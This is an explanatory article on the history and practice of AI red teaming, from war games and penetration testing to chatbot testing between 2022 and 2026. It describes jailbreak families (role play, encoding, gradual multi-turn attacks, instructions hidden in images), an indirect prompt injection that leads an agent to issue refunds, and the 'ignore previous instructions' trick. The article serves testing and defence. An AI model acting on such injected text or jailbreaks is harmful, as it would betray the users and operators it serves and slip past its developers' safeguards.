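# AI red teaming: what it is, how it differs from penetration testing, and how the profession has grown since 2023

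## Penetration tests and red teams before generative AI

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking or provoking an AI system to find out how it fails before someone else does. Most of the work concerns generative AI, which includes models that write text or make images and the products that run on them, such as chatbots. Testers try to make the system leak private data, explain how to build a weapon, insult its users or take actions nobody asked for. The name comes from military war games, and computer security specialists adopted it long before today's chatbots existed. They also had an older practice, penetration testing, which people often confuse with AI red teaming. AI red teaming borrows from both security practices but differs from them.

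### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, ran simulations with a blue team for the United States and a red team for the Soviet Union. The term "red team" took hold at RAND in the early 1960s.

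The Sigma games show what a red team did at that time. The Pentagon ran ten of them between 1962 and 1967, on the growing conflict in Southeast Asia, and some of the most senior officials in Washington played. Jacob Ganz explained the format at the Hoover Institution's public event *To War or Not to War* (2024). In the first game of 1964, a blue team played the United States and South Vietnam, a red team played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a yellow team played communist China. Each team received a scenario and responded as its government would, with messages setting out its military and political moves. A control team of experts then assessed the moves, updated the scenario and asked for another round.

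The red players had to pursue the enemy's aims, and this produced results that the blue side did not want. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes the red team of 1962 as saying "our objective was to win even though it might take years", while blue seemed to them to want only to avoid losing. In game after game, American bombing failed to break North Vietnam and the war dragged on, as it later did in reality. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, attacked the games as useless and biased. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

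That difficulty remained forty years later. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by an advisory committee to the US Department of Defense called the Defense Science Board, lists the usual reasons red teams fail, such as losing their independence or sitting too far from the people who make decisions. The report uses the term "red team" broadly, to include devil's advocates who criticise a plan, boards that offer independent judgment, and teams that play an adversary, for example by attacking a computer system.

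Computer security adopted mainly this adversarial part. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, which began using red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems. The best-known early case is Eligible Receiver 97, a June 1997 exercise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, described it as the first large-scale test of the American response to an attack on information infrastructure. An NSA red team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) recounts that the team used off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet, and got far enough into military networks to seriously degrade command and control. One of the team's leaders said afterwards that the defenders were on the run by the third day, and that the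 team had done only about 30% of what it could have.

The exercise also showed that the defenders had trouble telling a crime from a military attack, so they could not easily decide whether the armed forces or the police should respond. A list of software flaws would not have revealed this weakness. This time the results led to a change, and the Department of Defense set up its first joint cyber command in December 1998.

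### A penetration test, step by step

Rick Howard of The CyberWire, a security news outlet, traces penetration testing to the mainframe era of the 1960s and 1970s. The standard definitions now come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its online glossary defines penetration testing as a test in which assessors "typically working under specific constraints" try to get around or defeat a system's security features. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* divides the work into planning, discovery and attack, with reporting throughout.

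Suppose a small shop sells posters through its own website and hires a tester to attack it. The two sides first agree in writing what the test covers. The website and the customer database are in scope, but the payment company's servers are not, because the shop cannot authorize attacks on servers it does not own. A document called the rules of engagement sets the dates of the test and the methods the tester may use. NIST puts management's documented approval in this planning phase, before testing begins. Without that approval, the same acts would be a break-in. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a guide for practitioners, warns that testers who neglect this stage may face legal trouble.

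The next step is reconnaissance. An outside tester starts with little more than the site's address and collects whatever an attacker could learn from public sources, such as the address's registration records. The tester then uses scanning software to find which services the server offers to the internet. In the shop's case, the tester also finds an order-tracking page, where a customer enters an order number to see the delivery details.

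The tester types a stray quotation mark into the box, and the page returns a database error. This suggests that the website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. Normally the command means "show the order whose number is 1001". If a visitor types "1001 OR 1=1", it becomes "show every order whose number is 1001, or for which one equals one". One always equals one, so the database returns every order the shop has taken, with names and addresses. Security specialists call this attack SQL injection, after the language used for database commands.

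A scanner might have flagged the page as suspicious, but NIST points out that scanners check only for the possible existence of a flaw. The tester carries out the attack to confirm that the flaw is there, and stops after reading a few records, which are enough for proof. If one of those records had contained an administrator's password, the tester might have used it to get deeper into the system and search again from there. This is why NIST draws the attack phase with a loop back to discovery.

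The tester rates the flaw as severe because anyone on the internet can use it without an account, and it exposes every customer. In the report, the tester names the page, gives the exact input and the response, and recommends a fix. The shop's developer then rewrites the page to send the order number to the database separately from the command, so the database can treat it only as a value. In the NIST bulletin *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Radack (2008) urges organisations to look for root causes too. Here, the developer might discover that three other pages build their commands in the same unsafe way. Finally, the tester enters "1001 OR 1=1" again. The page now shows that no such order exists, so the tester can close the finding.

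The test is worth paying for because the shop's developer can reproduce the finding, explain it and fix it. The same input returns the same records every time, so anyone can check the finding. The flaw comes from one line of code, and changing that line fixes it for this input and every variant. Some conventional flaws are harder to reproduce. NIST also lists race conditions, which an attacker can exploit only in the moment when a program is running with special privileges. Hitting that moment may take many attempts, but the cause is still in code that a person can read.

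A clean report would not prove that the shop is secure. NIST describes an assessment as a snapshot of security at a given time, and the tester had a few days and a limited scope.

### What a red team exercise adds

NIST's glossary defines a *red team exercise* as a "simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions or business processes" under real-world conditions. A red team therefore targets what the organisation is trying to do, by any route the rules allow, whereas a penetration tester targets a system's security features. In its catalogue of security controls, NIST adds that these exercises also examine how well an organisation can defend itself, and that the attackers may work through email, telephone calls and personal conversation as well as through technology.

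If the poster shop grew into a company with a warehouse and its own security staff, the director might hire a red team and give it a single goal, to send a large refund to an account the team controls. The team might use the flaw in the order page, or it might call the help desk, pose as an employee who has lost a password, and never touch the website. It would move slowly to avoid alerting the defenders, and it would leave alone any flaw it did not need.

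The exercise may be what Radack calls covert testing, done without the IT staff's knowledge but with upper management's full knowledge and permission. Some organisations also appoint a trusted third party to make sure the staff check whether an attack is really under way before launching countermeasures. The director's final report is largely a timeline of when the team got in, which alarm went off, who read it and how long it took before somebody cut off the team's access. If the alarm sounded on the second day and nobody looked at it until the ninth, the company has to change who reads the alarms, because patching the website won't fix the delay.

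Covert testing takes longer and costs more than open testing, and it does not identify every vulnerability. A team that gets in through the help desk on the first morning may never look at the order page. An organisation that wants a list of flaws to repair is therefore better off with a penetration test, but it needs a red team exercise to find out whether it would notice an intruder.

In practice the line is less sharp, because a penetration test can also be covert. But commercial red teams still mainly sell the imitation of real attackers. The security firm Prism Infosec interviewed 18 organisations for *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the British government's technology department, DSIT. The study found that red teams invest heavily in research and use intelligence about current threats to match real attackers' methods as closely as commercial budgets allow.

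### Language models and how people attack them

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To produce an answer, it predicts one piece, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers turns the model into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions.

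At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software then picks one, usually partly at random. After the words "the shop opens at", for example, "nine" might have a probability of 60% and "ten" 25%. Someone who asks the same question five times will therefore get five slightly different answers, and occasionally one that differs in substance, because an early choice affects everything that follows. Developers can make the software always pick the most likely piece, but tiny differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can still alter an answer. Companies also replace the model behind a product from time to time. This disrupts the routine a tester would use on the web shop, because an attack that works once may fail on the next four attempts.

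The prompt is the text that goes into the model. In a commercial product, it usually has several parts. If the poster shop adds a chatbot to its website, the developer writes standing instructions, known as a system prompt, telling the chatbot to be polite, discuss only posters and orders, and never promise a discount. The customer's message follows, and the software may add the customer's order history or a page from the returns policy. The model processes all of this as one long sequence of text. Markers indicate which part came from whom, and training makes the model give priority to the developer's instructions, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

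Guardrails are measures developers use to try to stop a model from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for help making a bomb, and give it instructions in the system prompt. Many products also have separate filters that check the customer's message before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the customer.

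A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's guardrails. The user might ask for forbidden instructions as dialogue in a play, or spread the request over several messages that each look harmless. Writing a jailbreak requires no programming, and many consist of ordinary sentences.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. In both attacks, text that should be treated as data works as a command. A web shop can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation because they receive instructions and data in the same sequence. Some writers use "prompt injection" for anything a user types to override the developer's instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Indirect prompt injection is more distinct from jailbreaking because the attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads while doing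 a task for someone else.

The shop might give its staff an assistant that reads incoming email and can issue refunds. Specialists call such a system, in which a model uses tools and takes actions, an AI agent. An attacker emails a complaint that includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund the last ten orders to a certain account. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the model processes the hidden instruction too and may issue the refunds. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the employee here has made an ordinary request and the attacker has never had access to the assistant.

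## From network defence to chatbots, 2018 to 2023

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. The first industry teams studied attacks on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A malware classifier, for example, labels a file as safe or malicious. Spam filters and antivirus products already relied on classifiers, so anyone who could fool the model could get spam or malware through.

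An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing many pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A malware classifier is harder to fool because the altered file must still run. The attacker might pad a malicious program with text copied from a harmless one, check how the classifier labels it, and try again until the classifier gets it wrong. The attack has clearly worked if the classifier labels the program safe and the program still does its damage.

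DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, was one meeting place for people doing this work. According to the security company Robust Intelligence (2023), the conference's AI Village, a community of machine learning and security specialists, dates to 2018. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes the malware evasion contests that the community's members followed in those years. Few people could take part because contestants had to know both machine learning and reverse engineering, which is working out what a program does without its source code.

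Security specialists at the village often complained that academic papers on attacking AI had unrealistic threat models. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what access they have and what counts as success. The field came closer to ordinary security work in 2019, when Nick Landers and Will Pearce obtained the first machine learning entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Microsoft hired Hyrum Anderson to lead its AI red team the following year. The work still fitted the older idea of a red team fairly well, because it had an attacker, a defence to get past and a flaw for the manufacturer to fix.

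### Crowdworkers against a chatbot

Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, extended the method from classifiers to chatbots. In 2019 they asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through an online platform, to write offensive messages that a classifier would mistake for harmless ones. Retraining the classifier on the 16,000 examples they collected made it harder to fool. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) then had crowdworkers try to make a chatbot produce offensive messages.

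Each worker chatted with a bot for 14 turns, keeping the conversation natural while trying to provoke an unsafe reply. After every reply the worker marked it safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, guessed what share of the population would agree. Three other people then checked the labels. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations, in which about 40% of the messages were offensive. The bots wrote a third of those, so roughly a quarter of the bots' replies were offensive. The workers tended to get such replies by using offensive language themselves or by asking inappropriate questions.

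Xu and colleagues used the conversations as training data to build a better filter for the chatbot's messages. They named the method "Bot-Adversarial Dialogue". Two years later, researchers at the AI company Anthropic called the same collection a red team dataset.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) defined red teaming as adversarially probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. Under this definition, a red team doesn't have to enter a network or outwit defenders.

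The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and told them to "make the AI behave badly" by getting it to produce obnoxious, offensive and harmful replies. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Workers chose their own topics, wrote down their plan of attack and then usually sent one to four messages. Each time, the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Because a model's answers vary, this gave the worker two chances per message to get a harmful reply, and it gave the researchers pairs of replies to train on. Afterwards, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

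The workers did not know which model they faced. There were four kinds, each in three sizes, with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts):

- The plain model had one sample conversation to imitate and no safety measures.
- The prompted model had 14 sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- With rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 replies, a second model scored them for harmlessness, and the worker saw only the two with the best scores.
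- With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the researchers trained the prompted model to write replies that would earn high scores from the second model.

The researchers had trained the scoring model on the workers' choices between pairs of replies. To collect enough of these choices, they directed 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks at the largest prompted model. They also used the assistant's lowest harmlessness score from the scoring model in each conversation as a second measure of the attack's success.

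The workers rated the models that used rejection sampling as the hardest to attack, and their ratings showed no clear trend with model size. By the harmlessness scores, however, larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, and the largest did as well as those using rejection sampling. Ganguli and colleagues made this trend a headline finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because RLHF had trained the models to maximise that same score and the trend did not appear in the workers' ratings. Rejection sampling also had a drawback, because the models that used it often stayed harmless by being evasive.

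The researchers were surprised that the prompted model did no better than the plain one. In earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts, the sample conversations had made models noticeably less toxic. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person who keeps changing approach, which is a good reason to have people attack a model.

Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks, but other people often disagreed with them, a problem that did not arise in a malware contest. The researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Among the three reviewers and the original attacker, it was 0.32. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to at most 0.55.

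About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some used a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, because they were paid by the task. Discrimination and hate speech were the most common subjects. Requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing, such as lying and cheating, succeeded relatively often, perhaps because the harm was subtler. The researchers saw no attempts to get the model to write code for a cyberattack, although its training data included computer code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model would turn abusive if they asked it to play a malevolent character, an approach missing from the released data.

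Crowdwork was also slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, published by another group in the same year (2022), used a language model to generate the attacks automatically.

### The experts who tested GPT-4

Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers had asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. Ganguli and colleagues lacked the knowledge of weapons and chemistry to judge how harmful the answers were, and they suggested bringing in specialists. OpenAI brought in specialists for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks and safety measures, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. They came from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare.

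For the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the experts who tested GPT-4. Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the testing, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, used GPT-4 to suggest a new compound that could act as a nerve agent. He then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. Roya Pakzad, a researcher in technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses of AI, was surprised by the detail of the model's guidance on attacking military computer systems.

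This testing covered far more than an intruder's methods. White looked at what a user might do with the model's knowledge, and Pakzad at how the model treated people who meant no harm. OpenAI also had a research group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the group concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI called all of this red teaming, but acknowledged in a footnote that it was using the term loosely. Much of the work was stress testing and boundary testing, which look for unusual cases where a system fails. The company said it was working on clearer terminology, partly to avoid "false assurances".

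OpenAI used the findings to retrain the model, and Kahn and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer over the months, but Pakzad still found overt stereotypes in later versions. The choice of experts probably affected what they found. OpenAI acknowledged that most of them had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that its recruiting favoured risks already familiar to academics and AI companies. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester.

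### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to "internal and external red-teaming" in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the tests would check whether a model made it easier to develop weapons or hack computers, whether it discriminated and whether it might copy itself.

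Most of these companies already had their own staff test their systems. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, all of them now made a new commitment to let outside experts test their systems before release. The term "red teaming" now covered work for specialists ranging from biologists to people who study discrimination.

However, the promise applied only to future models more powerful overall than any already released, so it did not cover any chatbot that the public could then use. When more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead set their threshold at the most advanced model each company had produced itself. The companies did not have to meet any particular standard of testing. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments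 did not specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account.

### DEF CON 31

Three weeks later, members of the public were able to attack the models too. AI Village had first planned a contest for image generators, after visitors to DEF CON in 2022 enjoyed making them fail. Its organisers switched to text partly because pictures can disturb people more than words do. Ganguli and colleagues' paper, which had just appeared, helped them explain the idea.

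After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, thousands of people posted examples of its harmful answers, and the companies' lawyers and press officers assumed the contest's hackers would do the same. The organisers cancelled the contest in January 2023. They revived it after Austin Carson, founder of the non-profit SeedAI, arranged a successful trial with college students in March and the White House science office gave its support. The companies agreed to take part on condition that contestants would not know whose model they were attacking and that the findings would stay private for six months.

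The models came from eight developers, which Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* names as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Contestants chose from 21 tasks, each worth points, and submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. The graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or about 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which does not match their own counts.)

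A few tasks resembled computer security. In one, contestants had to extract a hidden credit card number. In another, they had to persuade a model playing the systems administrator of a fictitious company to make them an administrator too. These two tasks accounted for about a fifth of the conversations, but contestants had no real network to enter, and the rules for the administrator task forbade prompt injection. Most of the other tasks were harm probing, which means testing whether a model produces harmful output in a named category. Contestants tried to make a model invent a law, defame a real person, stereotype a group, excuse a human rights violation or get a sum wrong.

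ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates from the organisers' final report. The table lists some of these rates alongside the number of conversations given in the organisers' slides.

| What the contestant had to get from the model | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical error | 1,668 | 76% |
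| An invented place | 1,069 | 61% |
| False information about the law | 435 | 45% |
| Inconsistent treatment of majority and minority groups | 191 | 40% |
| A claim that some people are less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The percentages suggest that the models were better at refusing offensive requests than at getting facts right. They do not show how often a chatbot would fail in normal use, because contestants were trying to cause failures, could keep a conversation going until they got one, and submitted only the attempts they believed had worked. Readers also cannot use the results to rank the eight developers, because the data did not identify them and because some had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied products with extra filters.

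Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false assumption in it worked much better. When a contestant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, a chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on role play. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the final report's summary, which lists role play among the successful strategies. ITPro Today reports that the chatbots mostly resisted familiar role-play prompts, such as a request to act as an evil twin. Perhaps newer scripts still worked after the best-known ones had stopped working.

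Many of the failures at DEF CON did not require an enemy of the kind a traditional red team imitates. The question about Qatar, for example, could have come from someone who was misinformed. The organisers concluded that ordinary users might accidentally steer a model towards the answer they wanted, because people share their opinions when they chat with it. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, argued that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe.

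The White House saw this breadth as a strength. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) wrote for its science office that the event had shown red teaming could uncover bias, discrimination and privacy risks as well as safety and security problems. Mislove also wanted people from different backgrounds to do the testing. The organisers had seen the need for this at a rehearsal at Howard University in July, where one organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions.

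### A narrower practice and a broader definition

Michigan Public (2023) reported that contestants at the conference were hacking with words instead of code or hardware. The public could easily understand and try this, but it left out much of what security specialists meant by an attack. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that in public use, "AI red teaming" had come to mean mainly prompting a chatbot until it misbehaved. Publicity about GPT-4's expert testers had encouraged the same impression.

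CSET had two main objections to the narrow meaning. It excluded AI systems that do not work with language, which also need testing under unusual conditions, and it favoured safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defending a system against attackers). Typing into a chatbot, as contestants did at DEF CON, would not reveal whether an attacker could steal the model and remove its guardrails, take private data through a connected service, or tamper with the training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a particular word.

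The change was less complete inside the companies. CSET noted that Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had all published accounts of AI red teaming that included conventional security work. Google's covered attempts to copy a model or plant hidden behaviour in it, and NVIDIA's covered the whole process of developing one. This made the term harder to interpret, because one company's red team might have tried to steal the model while another's had only talked to it. CSET warned that, without a shared definition, a legal requirement for red teaming would be open to almost any interpretation. AI Village changed its approach at its next event, in 2024. Participants there practised reporting flaws in a single model, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024).

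In Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, President Biden officially defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities ...", usually by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in full. Its wording is close to a definition OpenAI had quoted in the GPT-4 system card, which concerned flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system". The order narrowed the target to AI but broadened what counted as a flaw to include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen undesirable behaviour and risks from misuse.

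This definition would cover almost everything called AI red teaming since 2018, from fooling a malware classifier to finding stereotypes in a chatbot's answers. Feffer and colleagues considered it too vague to base rules on, because it didn't specify which risks a red team should look for, who should take part, how they should report their findings or whether red teaming was enough by itself. When they compared six exercises, including Anthropic's crowdwork, the GPT-4 testing and DEF CON 31, they found no agreement on purpose, method or reporting. They warned that treating red teaming as an answer to every concern about AI came close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

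The order nevertheless gave the term practical importance by telling federal agencies to develop guidelines for red teaming and requiring companies building the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

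## How testers probe a generative model, 2022 to 2026

The official American definition of AI red teaming left open which risks a red team should look for, so each team has to choose its own. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, explain how Microsoft's red team makes the choice. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It describes a failure under five headings:

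- The system is the model or product under test.
- The actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user.
- The techniques are the steps the testers take.
- The weakness is the flaw that makes the failure possible.
- The impact is the harm that follows.

Where it can, the team names techniques using two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK for attacks on ordinary computer systems and MITRE ATLAS for attacks on AI. Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start there and work backwards, because their findings are then more likely to matter outside the test. The likely impact depends on what the system can do and where people use it. The same model might help a novelist with a plot and a hospital with patient records, and a mistake in the hospital could do far more damage.

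### One test from start to finish

Suppose the poster shop wants to test its new chatbot before customers use it. The tester chooses to try to make it give false answers about returns, which worry the owner more than swearing does because a customer who believes one may lose money.

The next step is the threat model, which CSET compares to a bank's decision about how to test its vault. If the bank fears burglars, its red team needs lockpicks and rope, but if it fears a smooth talker, the team needs personnel files. A team with the wrong equipment may find nothing and leave the bank with a false sense of security. For the shop, the actor is an ordinary customer who has misunderstood the returns policy and can use only the chat window. The chatbot fails if it gives the wrong deadline or denies a return that the policy allows. A customer who deliberately tries to talk the chatbot into a discount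 has a different aim, so the tester plans a separate test.

The tester now writes 40 probes, questions designed to bring out this failure. Some ask directly about the deadline. Some contain a false assumption, a tactic that worked well at DEF CON. Others come at the end of a long complaint or are in Spanish. The tester sends them to the finished chatbot, with its system prompt and filters in place, because the model alone might behave differently.

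Testers ask each question 25 times, always in a new conversation, because the model's answers vary. If a question gets a wrong answer 4% of the time, a tester who asks it once has a 96% chance of missing the problem. Asking 25 times lowers that chance to about 36%, and asking 50 times to about 13%.

The 40 questions produce 1,000 answers. Before reading any, the tester writes a rule for what counts as a failure. The tester then judges the answers, and a colleague separately judges a sample. They disagree about "you should normally be able to return it", which is vague but not false. They decide that a vague answer passes if it also links to the policy, add this to the rule and judge all the answers again.

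Under the final rule, 31 answers fail, and 24 of those come from a single question, which assumes that the shop never takes back sale items. The tester reports the exact questions, the full conversations, the date, the model version and the likely cost to a customer. The shop's developer can then fix the problem in several ways, such as adding the returns policy to every prompt or passing these questions to a member of staff. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies the risks, and the product teams develop the fixes.

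Finally, the tester asks all 40 questions again, along with reworded versions, because the repair may work only for the reported wording. The tester also asks some easy questions about returns, in case the chatbot now refuses to discuss them at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues call repeated rounds of testing and repair "break-fix cycles" and warn that a repair can introduce new risks. Microsoft used these cycles on its Phi-3 language models.

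### Families of adversarial prompts

To test how a model handles a hostile actor, testers use adversarial prompting, writing inputs meant to make the model break its rules. Individual prompts soon stop working as developers retrain their models, but most belong to a few families that have lasted.

In role play, the tester places a request inside a story, gives the model a character or invents a respectable purpose. A fictional setting brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse harmful requests. Microsoft's testers used a similar method to study scams. They told a language model that nobody would be harmed, and it complied with a request to deceive people. They then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. In the Phi-3 series, the larger models were generally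 better at following instructions, and the team suspects that this ability also makes a model easier to jailbreak.

Testers can disguise a request without changing its meaning by misspelling words, swapping letters for symbols, using a cipher or translating it into another language. A filter that searches for particular words may miss the disguised request, but the attack works only if the model can still decode it. A stronger model may therefore be vulnerable to a disguise that a weaker one cannot decode, and testing the weaker model with elaborate codes would probably waste the team's time.

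In a gradual attack, the tester starts with something harmless and moves towards the forbidden subject over several turns, building on the model's earlier answers. A filter that checks one message at a time may not detect the attack, and testers who send only single messages may not discover that the model is vulnerable to it.

A tester can also place the instructions in an image. Microsoft's team tried this on a model that accepts both pictures and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when the testers laid the instructions over a picture. The team blamed insufficient safety training. When the team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, however, the models' refusals held up surprisingly well, although Microsoft had done the later stage of training only in English. Testers therefore have to check each kind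 of input, because a guardrail that works for one may not work for another.

Academic researchers have put much effort into using a model's internal numbers to calculate a string of characters that will make it comply. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handwritten prompts often worked as well or better. The calculations take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. Real attackers therefore have little reason to use them while simpler methods work, and a red team that imitates real attackers should try the simpler methods first.

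### Harm probing with and without an attacker

In harm probing, the person who triggers the harmful output need not be hostile. The table uses the team's scheme to describe four of Microsoft's cases.

| System | Actor | Technique | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads text and images | Hostile user | Instructions placed in an image | Insufficient safety training | Help with illegal activities |
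| Language model connected to speech software | Scammer | Jailbreak, with advice on persuasion | Insufficient safety training | Victims lose money or have their identity stolen |
| Chatbot | User in distress | Role-played conversations over several turns | Unsuitable safety training | Damage to the user's mental health |
| Image generator | Ordinary user | Descriptions that leave out a person's gender | Bias in the model | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes |

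To test replies to users in distress, the testers played people who had lost a loved one, wanted advice about their mental health or said they intended to harm themselves. A list of banned words would be little use for judging the replies, because a chatbot might avoid every offensive word and still answer a grieving person coldly or agree with someone's hopeless view of life. Microsoft's team was therefore writing guidelines with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. For each situation, the guidelines give testers background, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and possible harms to the user, ranked by severity.

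The case fits the scheme awkwardly because Microsoft files the role play under "defense evasion", a security term for getting past protections, although a person in distress isn't trying to get past anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scheme does cover people who run into a failure by accident. They think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it than when someone has worked to extract it, and they note that most research on AI safety still assumes a hostile user.

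In the gender bias case, the testers wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. They sent each prompt to the image generator 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The repetition was essential because one picture of a male boss with a female secretary is not evidence of bias, but 48 such pictures out of 50 would show a strong tendency.

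Whether the tendency counts as a failure depends on the company's standard. A company could aim for an equal split or for the proportions found in real offices, and the same 50 pictures might meet one standard and fail the other. The team published four sample pictures but not the totals, so readers can see how the test worked but not how biased the generator was. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that such harms are difficult to measure. When a prompt produces something harmful, testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it happened, or whether everyone would call the result harmful.

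### Scale AI's test of cyber misuse

Computer security poses another problem for harm probing, because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A company's security staff might use a port scanner to find network services they should shut off, and an attacker could use the same program to find a way in. Most people who ask AI models for this kind of help are developers, students and defenders, so a model that refuses everyone also does harm.

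*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI tests models for such misuse. Scale sells this testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it has a commercial interest in making the risk look serious. Its method is still worth studying because Scale scores the request separately from the response.

Graders score the request before they read the answer, so that how dangerous the answer is doesn't affect how malicious the request seems. They then score the response by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. A user who gets an explanation of an attack must still write the program and find a target, while one who gets a working program only has to find a target.

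The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. Scale rates a working attack scanner as a medium finding if the user asked for help checking their own code, and as a critical finding if the user named a victim. Graders ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a penetration tester, and score what the user asks for. They also score a conversation as a whole, because three harmless-looking answers may add up to a working weapon. To catch models that refuse too much, testers write four versions of a request on one topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

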